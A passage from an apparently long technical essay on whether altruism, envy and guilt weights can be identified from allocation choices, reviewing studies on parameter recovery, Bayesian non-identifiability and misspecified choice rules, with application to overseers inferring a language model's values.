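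Whether P and Q remain twins in larger groups depends on how the chooser combines its concern for several recipients. Suppose the chooser gets 4 and two recipients get 2 and 6. If the chooser averages over the recipients, both in its altruism and in its comparisons, this allocation is worth 3.8 to both P and Q, and the two agents stay identical in groups of any size. If it adds over the recipients instead, the allocation is worth 5.6 to P and 4.8 to Q. P still has a twin in three-person games, but that twin has s = 0.9, while Q has s = 0.7. An observer who sees only three-person games then still can't tell P from its twin. One who sees both two-person and three-person games can separate all the agents, provided that their weights stay the same in both.

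Existing models differ in how they account for group size. In the many-player versions given in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021), Fehr and Schmidt divide their comparisons by the number of other players, while the economist John Ledyard's model of altruism adds up everyone else's payoffs. If Ledyard's altruism were combined with Fehr and Schmidt's comparisons, an observer could tell the motives apart by varying the size of the group. However, Engelmann warned that applying the concern for totals across groups of different sizes leads to implausible predictions.

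### Dividing a fixed sum

Many experiments offer less variety than this, because they ask the chooser to divide a fixed amount. As in the earlier pot-splitting example, each extra unit kept adds s − a − 2β to utility while the chooser is ahead and s − a + 2α while the chooser is behind. The observer can learn only these two numbers, each divided by τ, and only the first if the chooser is never behind.

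When every choice divides a fixed total, agents that other choices would tell apart can become indistinguishable. Take an altruist with s = 1 and a = 0.6, and another chooser with s = 1, no altruism, β = 0.3 and α = −0.3. Each gains 0.4 in utility from every unit it keeps instead of giving away, whether it has more or less than the other party, so they divide every pot in the same way. Varying the total separates them. At τ = 1, the altruist chooses (3, 5) over (3, 1) 92% of the time, and the other chooser does so 77% of the time.

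An observer can learn even less from a perfectly consistent chooser. In this model, such a chooser keeps everything, gives everything away or splits equally, except when exactly indifferent. An equal split shows only that keeping more is unattractive when ahead and attractive when behind. A chooser with s = 1, no altruism and guilt of 0.6 would split equally, and so would one with s = 1, a = 0.9, and envy and guilt of 0.1 each. Stanley and colleagues make a related point about models that contain only s and a, which predict all-or-nothing giving. Researchers have to add something to these models to explain gifts in between, and their estimate of altruism then depends on what they added.

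| What the observer sees | What it can learn about the five parameters |
|---|---|
| Varied allocations, somewhat noisy choices | (s + a)/τ, (s + α)/τ and (s − β)/τ |
| Varied allocations, perfectly consistent choices | At most the ratios between those three numbers |
| Fixed sums, chooser sometimes ahead and sometimes behind | (s − a − 2β)/τ and (s − a + 2α)/τ |
| Fixed sums, chooser always ahead | (s − a − 2β)/τ |

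In the second row, consistency limits what the observer can learn, because a chooser that always takes the better option never shows how much better it is. The observer needs some inconsistency to measure that.

### Settling the tie by convention

Published studies still report a single value for each weight. They can do so because the researchers have restricted the model, often reasonably, to keep it simple, and the restriction leaves only one motive from each set that predicts the same choices.

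Because there are two flat directions, the researcher needs two restrictions. Setting s = 1 is common but not enough if the temperature is also unknown. An agent with s = 1, a = 0.5, α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and τ = 1.5 chooses exactly as P does at τ = 1. So does an agent with s = 1, a = 0, α = −0.3, β = 0.5 and τ = 1. The researcher also has to fix the temperature, drop one of the other terms or link two weights.

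The table describes the same chooser under different restrictions, with the temperature fixed at 1. The results would be the same whether the data came from P or Q.

| Restriction | s | a | α (envy) | β (guilt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt (agent P) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| No envy (agent Q) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| No separate altruism | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| No self-interest | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
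| Envy equal to guilt | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In a model with no separate altruism term, this chooser has negative envy, which Charness and Rabin's model allows but Fehr and Schmidt's does not. Abels and colleagues use a single penalty on the absolute gap, |X − Y|, which sets envy equal to guilt. Their method would estimate that P and Q each give 40% of their payoff weight to the other party, when the true shares are 50% for P and 30% for Q.

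The last row comes from a small penalty that Stanley and colleagues put on the size of the weights, because without it their fitting program often stopped early or drifted in directions where the fit barely changed. They describe its effect on the estimates as slight, which should be true when the choices favour one set of weights. But when different sets of weights fit the choices exactly equally well, even a tiny penalty determines which of them the program reports.

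### Settling the tie with a curve

Raising each payoff and each gap to the exponent γ can break the tie without dropping any weight. The identity then fails because the difference between two payoffs, each raised to γ, no longer equals their difference raised to γ. With γ = 1.3, P chooses (5, 5) over (5, 3) 88% of the time and Q does so 84% of the time. With γ = 1.1, the rates are 78% and 77%, and at γ = 1 they are equal.

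This separation depends on where the exponent goes. Suppose the chooser values the payoffs as x^γ and y^γ and then compares those values, so that the guilt term is β·max(x^γ − y^γ, 0). The identity holds for x^γ and y^γ as it did for x and y, so P and Q again have the same choice probabilities for every value of γ. With γ = 1.3, both choose (5, 5) 88% of the time.

Both versions are psychologically reasonable, and Stanley and colleagues included both among their 526 candidate functions. Their best five-parameter function applies a curve to the gap, while their best four-parameter function applies a curve to each payoff before taking the gap. An observer can choose between such functions by comparing how well they fit the data. But the estimate of altruism then depends on exactly how sensitivity grows with payoff size, which has no obvious connection with whether the chooser cares about anyone.

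### What Bayes' rule does along a flat direction

A Bayesian observer doesn't have to adopt any of these restrictions, because it can assign probability to all the twins at once. But their relative odds remain the same as in the prior, because twins give every choice the same likelihood.

Suppose an observer assigns prior probabilities of 20% to P, 10% to Q and 70% to a purely selfish chooser with s = 1 and all other weights zero. All three have τ = 1. The observer then sees the AI system repeatedly choose (3, 5) over (4, 2).

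| Choices seen | Agent P | Agent Q | Selfish chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 34% | 17% | 49% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 0.04% |

The choices rule out selfishness, which more than triples the probability of P, but they don't help distinguish P from Q. P is twice as probable as Q at the end only because it was twice as probable at the start. The increase in P's probability could easily be mistaken for evidence that the chooser values both payoffs equally.

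The same thing happens with continuous weights. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains it with a definition from the statistician Philip Dawid. Let φ stand for the three numbers that choices can determine, and let c be the chooser's position along the flat direction. Then c is non-identifiable when

P(c | φ, choices) = P(c | φ)

Once the observer knows φ, the choices provide no further information about c. Learning φ can still change beliefs about a single weight, because it rules out many of that weight's possible values, but this improvement eventually stops.

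Suppose an observer knows that τ = 1 and gives each of the four weights an independent normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With unlimited choices from either P or Q, its estimate of altruism will settle at 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.25. That is half the prior's standard deviation, and more choices cannot reduce it further. The 95% range runs from about −0.04 to 0.94, so the observer cannot rule out zero altruism. The estimate matches the one in the table's last row because a normal prior centred on zero favours small weights in the same way as a penalty on their squares.

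Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, wrote that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" when analysing a non-identified model. The analysis is always possible with a proper prior, one whose probabilities sum to one, but the data will be uninformative about some quantity. For the observer above, that quantity is s − a − α + β, which equals −0.2 for P and 0.6 for Q. Even a million choices would not change the observer's belief about it.

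A uniform prior does not avoid the problem. If the observer treats all weights from minus infinity to infinity as equally plausible, its prior is improper, and the posterior along the flat direction never becomes a valid probability distribution. If it treats all weights between −1 and 1 as equally plausible, the posterior is valid and, for choices made by P or Q at a known temperature, makes every altruism weight between 0 and 1 equally likely. The observer might then conclude that altruism is certainly not negative, but only because of the limits it set. An altruism weight of −0.1 would need a self-interest weight of 1.1, which the observer ruled out before it saw any choices.

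## How accurately are the parameters recovered from realistic amounts of data?

Even when choices determine a parameter in principle, a few dozen noisy choices may not be enough to estimate it accurately. Researchers check this with a parameter recovery test, in which they simulate choosers with known weights, fit the model to the simulated choices alone, and compare the fitted weights with the true ones. This is an easy test, because the fitted utility function is the same one that produced the choices.

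### Sixty games and seven parameters

Stanley and colleagues tested recovery on 73 simulated choosers who each played 60 games, about as many as each of their 73 students played as the chooser. When the utility function had one parameter, the correlation between true and fitted values was 0.97. The average correlation fell to 0.63 with seven parameters and 0.44 with nine.

The seven parameters are four weights and three exponents, with one exponent each for the chooser's own payoff, the other's payoff and the gap. Some parameters are much easier to recover than others. The table's last two columns are rough calculations from the correlations. They assume that the values follow a bell curve and that the variance of the errors halves when the number of games doubles.

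| Parameter | Correlation after 60 games | Chance of ranking two choosers correctly | Games needed for a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.86 | 83% | 90 |
| Self-interest | 0.83 | 81% | 115 |
| Envy | 0.71 | 75% | 250 |
| Guilt | 0.60 | 70% | 450 |
| Two of the exponents | below 0.40 | below 63% | more than 1,300 |

Guessing would rank two choosers correctly half the time, so 60 games say little about the two weakest exponents.

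Exponents are hard to recover because changing a weight can largely offset a change in an exponent. Suppose a purely self-interested chooser with τ = 1 picks between two amounts for itself, and its utility difference is s times the gap between the amounts, raised to γ. The table compares s = 0.6 and γ = 1 with s = 0.48 and γ = 1.2.

| Gain from the better option | Probability of taking it, s = 0.6, γ = 1 | Probability of taking it, s = 0.48, γ = 1.2 |
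|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 62% |
| 2 | 77% | 75% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% |
| 4 | 92% | 93% |

Unlike the exact ties described earlier, these choosers behave differently, so an observer with enough data could tell them apart. But the largest difference is under three percentage points, and the observer would need about 1,200 repetitions of that one game for the difference to reach two standard errors. Until then, the estimate of self-interest could be off by a fifth.

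Beliefs are also hard to recover. In the simulation of 945 pairs described earlier, Stanley and colleagues estimated each observer's starting guess about altruism from its predictions over 25 rounds. The estimates correlated with the true starting guesses at 0.755, which leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, although Stanley and colleagues call the recovery accurate.

An overseer can collect more data than a psychologist can. Students get bored, and these students had eight seconds per response, but a language model can play thousands of games. If an AI system answers consistently from one game to the next, the sample size therefore depends on cost. But if the observer assumes the wrong utility function, more games will not correct it.

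### Why an average can be better than its parts

The table below shows how much the noise matters for individual students' fitted weights. It gives approximate 95% margins for one student and for the average. The margin for one student combines the recovery correlations with the spread of the fitted weights, and the margin for the average is based on the standard error for 73 people.

| Weight | Average of 73 students | Margin for the average | Margin for one student |
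|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | ±0.08 | ±0.40 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | ±0.06 | ±0.27 |
| Envy | 0.02 | ±0.08 | ±0.49 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | ±0.09 | ±0.64 |

A student with a fitted guilt weight of 0.26 could have a true weight anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, which covers most of the range the model allows. The average across students is far more precise because random errors raise some estimates and lower others, so the errors mostly cancel.

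Stanley and colleagues checked their group results with a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies. This check can support a claim about the group even when the estimates for individual members are unreliable. On average, the members clearly put weight on their own payoff and dislike being ahead, if the utility function is right. Their average altruism is too close to zero to tell whether it is positive or negative.

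Estimation errors are more likely to distort a count of people with negative altruism weights than an average weight. Stanley and colleagues report that 51% of the students had negative weights, which they describe as sadistic or spiteful preferences. But if every student had a true weight of 0.05, errors of this size would still give more than a third of them negative estimates. Stanley and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the apparent spite may be punishment for earlier choices, because the students met the same partners repeatedly.

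Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If the wrong exponent raises each student's guilt weight by 0.1, it also raises the average by 0.1, and a bootstrap will not reveal this because every resample contains the same error. Averaging also doesn't help an overseer who wants to know about one particular system, because even a precise estimate of the average altruism of twenty language models could describe the one about to be deployed poorly.

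### Choosing among 526 utility functions

A shared error of this kind is likely whenever the observer picks a utility function for convenience. Stanley and colleagues therefore compared 476 utility functions on the data from their 73 students in an earlier version of the paper, and 526 in the later one. They generated the functions by including or leaving out features such as an altruism term, separate penalties for being ahead and behind, and exponents. A function could measure payoffs singly, as differences between the two options, as ratios, or relative to a midpoint of 3.

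They ranked the functions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises complexity:

BIC = k·ln(n) + 2·L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of responses and L is the loss introduced earlier, the sum of negative log probabilities. Lower scores are better. With the 6,880 choices and predictions in the earlier version, each extra parameter adds 8.8 points, so it has to reduce the loss by at least 4.4 to be worth including.

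The table shows the best function at each of several sizes from that version. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the function gave to a student's actual response. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Parameters | What the best function includes | BIC above the winner's | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An exponent on payoffs, with self-interest fixed at 1 | 1,444 | 62% |
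| 2 | The same, plus altruism | 769 | 65% |
| 4 | Self-interest, altruism, one penalty for any gap, one exponent | 237 | 68% |
| 5 | The same, with envy and guilt separate | 188 | 68% |
| 7 | The same, with three exponents | 0 | 69% |
| 9 | The same, plus extra weights for relative losses | 17 | 69% |

The seven-parameter function fits much better than the five-parameter function by BIC, where a difference of 10 points is usually considered decisive, but it improves prediction by only about one percentage point. The extra parameters are exponents, which are estimated least accurately from 60 games. BIC measures whether a parameter helps predict the group's pooled responses, and a parameter can do that even if it is almost impossible to estimate for any one person. The five-parameter function may be the better choice for an observer who mainly wants the weights. Stanley and colleagues allow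 that some modellers may accept a single exponent for simplicity, but they regard five parameters as the minimum.

The later version also compares the winner with classic models from economics, which ranked between 255th and 454th out of 526. Results in the earlier version help explain these low ranks. Across pairs of functions that differed in only one feature, adding exponents improved BIC by 967 points on average and adding altruism improved it by 433, while fixing self-interest at 1 worsened it by 219. Fehr and Schmidt's model fixes self-interest at 1 and has no exponents or separate altruism term.

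The rankings may make the classic models look worse than they are. Many of the competing models are nearly identical, so dozens of variants that share one useful feature, such as exponents, can rank above a model that lacks it. The average benefit of a feature also depends on which other models are included. Applying exponents directly to payoffs worsened BIC by 565 points on average, but improved it by about 225 once Stanley and colleagues excluded three unusual families of function. The comparison also used only one kind of game, with payoffs from 1 to 5, whereas economists value Fehr and Schmidt's model for explaining behaviour in many different games with few parameters.

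The function that fits best overall may also not suit everyone. In the earlier version, Stanley and colleagues fitted the functions to the whole group and warned that this could hide differences between individuals. In the later version, they found that a second function, with a different form, described 37 of the 73 students better. If about half the students weigh payoffs differently, their altruism weights under the best overall function are not quite on the same scale as everyone else's, so ranking all 73 together becomes questionable.

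### One experiment, several ratios

The choice of function can change the main result. Stanley and colleagues have published two quite different accounts of how much more the same students value their own payoff than the other person's. The introduction to the earlier version of their paper gives one, apparently left over from a previous round of fitting. The results section of that version gives the other, and the later version keeps the ratio reported there.

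| | Introduction | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Function | One exponent, applied to each payoff | Three exponents, applied to differences between payoffs |
| Average ratio of self-interest to altruism | 3.05 | 8.97 |
| Students with negative altruism | 27% | 51% |
| Students with negative self-interest | 16% | 11% |

The share of students with negative altruism nearly doubled, even though their choices didn't change. The new function is probably part of the reason. The fitting method may be another, since the earlier version describes two penalties on the weights. One pulls every weight towards zero, while the other pulls self-interest towards 1 and altruism towards zero. The second penalty would raise the ratio if it was used for these estimates.

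Much of the jump from 3 to 9 may come from averaging ratios, because a denominator close to zero can inflate the average. Suppose two students both have s = 0.6 and a = 0.1, so the true ratio is 6. If noise changes their altruism estimates to 0.18 and 0.02, the ratios become 3.3 and 30. Those ratios average 16.7, even though the altruism estimates still average 0.1.

Self-interest as a share of the sum of self-interest and altruism is a more stable measure than the ratio of the two. The two students' shares are 0.77 and 0.97, which average 0.87, or about 6.6 to 1. Stanley and colleagues also report a mean share of 0.755 for their students, or about 3 to 1.

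The ratio of 8.97 and the share of 0.755 come from only 30 students, because Stanley and colleagues dropped anyone with a negative weight on either payoff. Neither statistic makes much sense for such people, but removing them leaves a more altruistic group than the original 73. Dividing the average self-interest of all 73 by their average altruism gives about 14 to 1. The same set of fitted weights can therefore give a ratio of about 3 (the share of 0.755 expressed as a ratio), 9 or 14, depending on which students are included and how their weights are summarized.

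The two accounts are also hard to compare because s/a has a fairly direct meaning only when both payoffs have the same exponent. When the exponents differ, the rate at which the chooser trades one payoff for the other depends on the stakes. The results section reports average exponents of 0.83 for the chooser's own payoff and 1.34 for the other's. With these exponents, as a difference in payoffs grows from one unit to four, the self-interest term grows about 3.1 times and the altruism term about 6.4 times. A chooser with a ratio of 9 to 1 for differences of one unit would therefore have a ratio of about 4.4 to 1 for differences of four. The old ratio of 3.05 and the new share of 3 to 1 are different statistics from different functions, so their agreement may be a coincidence.

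### A motive that the function leaves out

An observer can also go wrong by leaving out a motive. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, studied a motive that the four-weight function doesn't include, which they call a Kantian moral concern. A person with this concern asks how they would fare if the roles were reversed and the other person acted as they do.

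They gave 453 participants in Toulouse a series of choices between leaving two payoffs alone and taking a gain G that cost the other person L. For example, a participant could keep (150, 100) or take (165, 90). The chooser was always ahead. With s = 1 and no separate altruism term, someone who cares only about payoffs and dislikes being ahead takes the gain when

G/(G + L) ≥ β

The threshold in the example is 15/25, or 0.6, so only a person with a guilt weight of 0.6 or less would take the gain. A Kantian concern of strength κ makes a person more reluctant. When participants know that they could end up in either role, such a person takes the gain only if G − κL ≥ β(G + L), which is the same as

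G/(G + L) ≥ (β + κ)/(1 + κ)

A person with β = 0.1 and κ = 0.2 therefore behaves exactly like someone with no Kantian concern and a guilt weight of 0.25. Adding random noise doesn't distinguish the two, because a small change in temperature makes every choice probability match as well. A Bayesian observer whose model omits κ would become more and more certain that the guilt weight is 0.25, and a goodness-of-fit test on these choices would not detect the error.

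Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe tried to separate the motives by varying whether they reminded people that the roles were random. The reminder should not affect someone who cares only about the payoffs. But when the same people faced neutrally worded choices with and without the reminder, they were about 15 percentage points less likely to take the gain with it. This suggests that payoffs alone did not explain their choices, though a reminder could also make people more generous for other reasons.

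The wording also affected choices. Half of the choices used neutral labels, while the other half described the same payoffs as a seller deciding whether to sell a defective product. Among people who did not get the reminder, the median number of selfish choices out of 20 was 8 with neutral labels and 11 with market ones. For perfectly consistent choosers, these medians correspond to guilt weights of about 0.22 and 0.13, so an observer who used only the market wording would infer much less guilt.

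The choice of payoffs also limits the estimates. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe picked their 20 sets of payoffs to maximize the chance of detecting the effect of the reminder. The thresholds run from 0.03 to 0.6, and 16 of the 20 are 0.26 or lower, so the choices separate people with little guilt well but separate the rest poorly. For example, a consistent chooser with β = 0.35 makes the same choices as one with β = 0.42. Anyone with a guilt weight above 0.6 always leaves the payoffs alone, so their choices put no upper limit on the estimate. Without a prior or an imposed bound, a fitting program can keep raising β for such a person without worsening the fit.

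In every version of the task, some participants never took the gain and others always did. From their choices, we can infer only that their weight lies beyond one end of the scale, so a test that is well designed to compare groups can still measure individuals poorly.

### Do the estimates carry over?

A good estimate should also predict what the same person does in other situations. People are fairly consistent within one kind of game, as Andreoni and Miller found in their token-splitting experiment. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) had each subject play many more dictator games, which gave them enough data to estimate a utility function for each person.

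In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) asked whether this consistency extends to different games. They had 72 people play four games once each, without feedback, and used two of the games to estimate each person's envy and guilt parameters in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

To estimate the guilt weight β, they offered people a series of choices between (20, 0) and an equal split (k, k), with k rising from £0 to £20. A person is indifferent when 20 − 20β = k, so β = 1 − k/20. The average person switched to the equal split at about £11 each, which implies a β of 0.45.

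They estimated envy from an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of £20 and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. A person whose smallest acceptable offer is £m has an envy weight of about m/(20 − 2m). The estimate is less precise for people who hold out for larger offers. Someone who rejects £4 but accepts £5 has an envy weight between 0.33 and 0.5, while someone who rejects £8 but accepts £9 has one between 2 and 4.5, a range about 15 times as wide.

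Eleven people switched back and forth or had no single lowest acceptable offer, so Blanco and colleagues dropped them and analysed the other 61. They then tested whether the two weights predicted behaviour in the remaining games. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. If the first player cooperates, the second can also cooperate, for £14 each, or defect and get £17 while the first player gets £7. Defecting is worth 17 − 10β to the second player, where β is the guilt weight, so the model predicts that second players with β above 0.3 will cooperate.

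The model predicted the group's behaviour fairly well, but it often failed for individuals. People's envy and guilt weights explained little of what the same people did in the other games. This can happen because a group result doesn't depend on who does what. Suppose the model predicts that people with guilt weights above 0.3 will cooperate. If 60% of people have such weights and 60% cooperate, the model looks right for the group even if most of the cooperators have lower weights. Blanco and colleagues also found one case where the model had some success for individuals but failed for the group.

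They suggest that the model's weights capture different motives in different games, and these motives are only weakly related within a person. A person might reject a low offer to punish the proposer, or cooperate with someone who has already cooperated to return the favour. Neither motive can affect a choice between (20, 0) and (11, 11), because the recipient has done nothing to punish or repay.

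Noise probably explains part of the failure too. When a researcher measures two traits imperfectly, the correlation between the measurements is weaker than the correlation between the traits. If each measurement correlates at 0.7 with its trait, two perfectly correlated traits will appear to correlate at only 0.49. Blanco and colleagues observed each person playing each game once, so the weak correlations do not prove that people's preferences change from game to game. Whatever the cause, the correlations show that a short test in one game poorly predicts what a particular person will do in another.

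The evidence on stability over time is more encouraging, at least when the task stays the same. Murphy and colleagues' social value orientation scores were stable over a week. Bruhin and colleagues also found that their three types, strong altruists, moderate altruists and a spiteful minority, were stable over time. They estimated one set of weights for each type from many people's choices, so errors tend to cancel as they do in an average.

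Iriberri and Rey-Biel found that people drifted towards selfishness when they repeated their choices, which suggests the opposite. Some of the changes of type may be due to the study's categories, since a person near the boundary between two types can cross it by changing one or two answers. But random crossings would tend to go in both directions, so they are unlikely to explain the whole drift.

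## Can values be separated from mistakes and habits?

Every choice depends both on what the chooser values and on how the chooser turns those values into action. A person whose choices become more selfish with repetition may have changed their values, or may have come to understand the game better and stopped making mistakes. The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, but they can also be systematic. For example, a language model that tends to pick the first option will look generous if the generous option is always listed first.

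### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how an agent decides. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, the procedure that turns R into behaviour. Their observer already knows the agent's behaviour π completely, so watching for longer would add nothing. It only has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

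Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that maps reward functions to behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward function it is given, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any values.

If a chooser always picks the allocation with the larger x + 0.5y, all five accounts in the table predict the same choices in every game.

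| Account | What the chooser values | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Generous maximiser | s = 1, a = 0.5 | Takes the option with the highest utility |
| Spiteful minimiser | s = −1, a = −0.5 | Takes the option with the lowest utility |
| Indifferent rule-follower | Nothing (all weights are zero) | Takes the option with the larger x + 0.5y |
| Devoted rule-follower | Following that rule | Takes the option with the highest utility |
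| Failed rebel | Breaking that rule | Takes the option with the lowest utility |

The spiteful minimiser wants both parties to have less, but by mistake it always chooses the option it wants least. Adding noise to its choices doesn't distinguish it from the generous chooser, because multiplying both the weights and the temperature τ by −1 leaves every choice probability unchanged, as doubling both does. At τ = −1, the spiteful chooser takes (3, 5) over (4, 2) 62% of the time, exactly as the generous one does at τ = 1. An observer who requires τ to be positive therefore rules out the spiteful chooser before seeing any choices.

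Opposite values can also produce the same action when the agent's beliefs differ. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better cards. The two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and calling is sensible under either.

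This creates a problem for Bayes' rule, because the observer can't calculate how likely some behaviour is under given values without averaging over the possible planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners p, or decision procedures, so the observer needs a prior over them, P(p), before the choices can count as evidence about values. Assuming the softmax rule means choosing a prior that gives every other procedure a probability of zero.

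### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

The indifferent rule-follower's planner can contain the rule "take the larger x + 0.5y" instead of listing a choice for each of the 600 games in which the two options differ, so this account is about as short as the generous one. The spiteful account needs only two extra minus signs, one for the values and one for the procedure. The same holds for any behaviour. Every account has to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The three accounts built around following or breaking the rule need only a few more lines than that program, so they are among the simplest.

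Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account people would find reasonable is more complex than these. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so choosing one account takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

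This part of the argument is weaker, and they label it a conjecture. We learn more from an account of someone's values and biases than from a record of their behaviour, but the account could still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. Similarly, we learn more from a physical law than from a list of the events it explains, and the law is usually much shorter. If the reasonable account is the shortest, a preference for simpler accounts would give it some advantage over the indifferent one, but would do little to exclude the spiteful minimiser, the most worrying alternative for anyone who plans to act on the inferred values.

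### How far modest assumptions go

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and still hope that an observer who starts with a few of them could infer values from data.

In an allocation game, even a weak assumption about a chooser's values can strongly favour one explanation of its choices over another. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 95% chance that a chooser likes having more for itself (s = 1) and a 5% chance that it dislikes it (s = −1), and knows that it cares about nothing else. The observer considers the chooser equally likely to maximise or minimise its utility. If the chooser reliably takes (4, 3) over (3, 3), it must be either a maximiser that likes its payoff or a minimiser that dislikes it, and the observer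 should be 95% confident that it is the first. If the observer instead thought that 90% of choosers maximise, that confidence would be 99.4%, and seeing more choices would not change either figure.

The assumption is fairly safe for people, who can spend what they win. It is less safe for a language model, because it usually can't exchange the points in a text-based game for anything.

Excluding the absurd accounts one at a time doesn't work as well. Armstrong and Mindermann consider requiring the values and the planner to be about equally complex, which would rule out the three accounts based on the rule. But an account could still combine them, using one in some situations and another in the rest. For example, a chooser might plausibly care about the other party when ahead and merely follow a habit when behind.

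Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two sets of assumptions. Their simulated agents moved around small grid worlds where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards, and each kind also had a noisy version. A neural network had to learn both how the agents planned and what their rewards were.

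Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because a spiteful agent that minimises reward can be just as consistent. So they also either assumed that the agent is close to optimal, by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner, or included tasks in which the observer already knows the rewards. The table shows how much of the available reward someone would collect by acting on the inferred values, averaged over all 12 kinds of agent.

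| What the observer assumes | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent follows the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Unknown planning, with rewards known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown planning, but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown planning, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

Modest assumptions worked well here, and leaving them out gave very poor results. Assuming perfect planning gave 87% when the agent did plan perfectly, but only 8.5% when it followed the softmax rule, which was nearly as bad as leaving the modest assumptions out.

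The method that recovered almost nothing about the agents' values was the best at predicting their actions. In new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimal planning. A model can therefore predict actions well without having correctly separated values from planning.

These results come from simulated agents, most of which were close to optimal. Learning the planning procedure also reduced the reward recovered. For the perfect planner, an exact model of planning recovered 98% of the available reward, while the network trained with known rewards recovered 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

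*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer rewards from imperfect behaviour, using examples where the true rewards are known. An overseer of a language model rarely has such examples. The overseer can instruct the language model to value something, but it may not do so.

### When the assumed choice rule is slightly wrong

An observer who has ruled out the absurd accounts can still get the choice rule wrong in ordinary ways. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's actions, usually over many steps, and their results assume unlimited data.

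The answer depends on what the observer wants to know. An observer that assumes a softmax rule can still identify the best action if the chooser follows a different rule, as long as that rule gives every action some chance and the best action the highest chance. To rank every possible course of action, including gambles between them, the observer also needs the relative sizes of the utility differences. It can recover these only if the chooser really follows a softmax rule, although it can be wrong about the temperature. If the observer instead assumes a perfectly optimal agent, its inference is reliable in either case only when that assumption is exactly right.

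Estimates of altruism depend on relative sizes, so even a simple departure from softmax can distort them. Suppose a chooser has s = 3, a = 0.5 and τ = 1, with no envy or guilt, but 20% of the time it ignores the payoffs and picks at random.

| Choice | Without random picks | With random picks | Utility difference a softmax observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) over (3, 3) | 95% | 86% | 1.83 instead of 3 |
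| (3, 4) over (3, 3) | 62% | 60% | 0.40 instead of 0.5 |

The observer correctly finds that the chooser prefers a higher payoff for each party. But it estimates that the chooser values its own payoff 4.6 times as much as the other's, when the true ratio is 6. The random picks make the chooser look more altruistic than it is, and more choices would only make the observer more confident in the wrong ratio.

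Habits can even reverse the inferred preference. If the second option is better by 0.5, but the pull towards whichever option comes first is worth 1, the chooser takes the first option 62% of the time at τ = 1. The observer can cancel this pull by showing the options in both orders and averaging the log-odds, but only if they have thought of the habit.

Mistakes about planning are harder to correct. Skalse and Abate found that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, the number that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. They required the inferred values to imply exactly the right best actions, which left open whether a small error would do much harm. The follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that for a wide class of models, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount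 factor removes the guarantee of an accurate inference.

Knowing the form of the discounting may not be enough either. People seem to discount hyperbolically, which can make them prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 on day 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that the behaviour of such agents is generally not enough to identify their best course of action. One-shot allocation choices avoid these problems because they have no later rounds to discount.

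Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give more reason for optimism. They first proved that a tiny error in the assumed choice rule can produce a very large error in the inferred values. But the proof works by changing the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which is unlikely to occur naturally. It also requires a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't cover a choice between two allocations.

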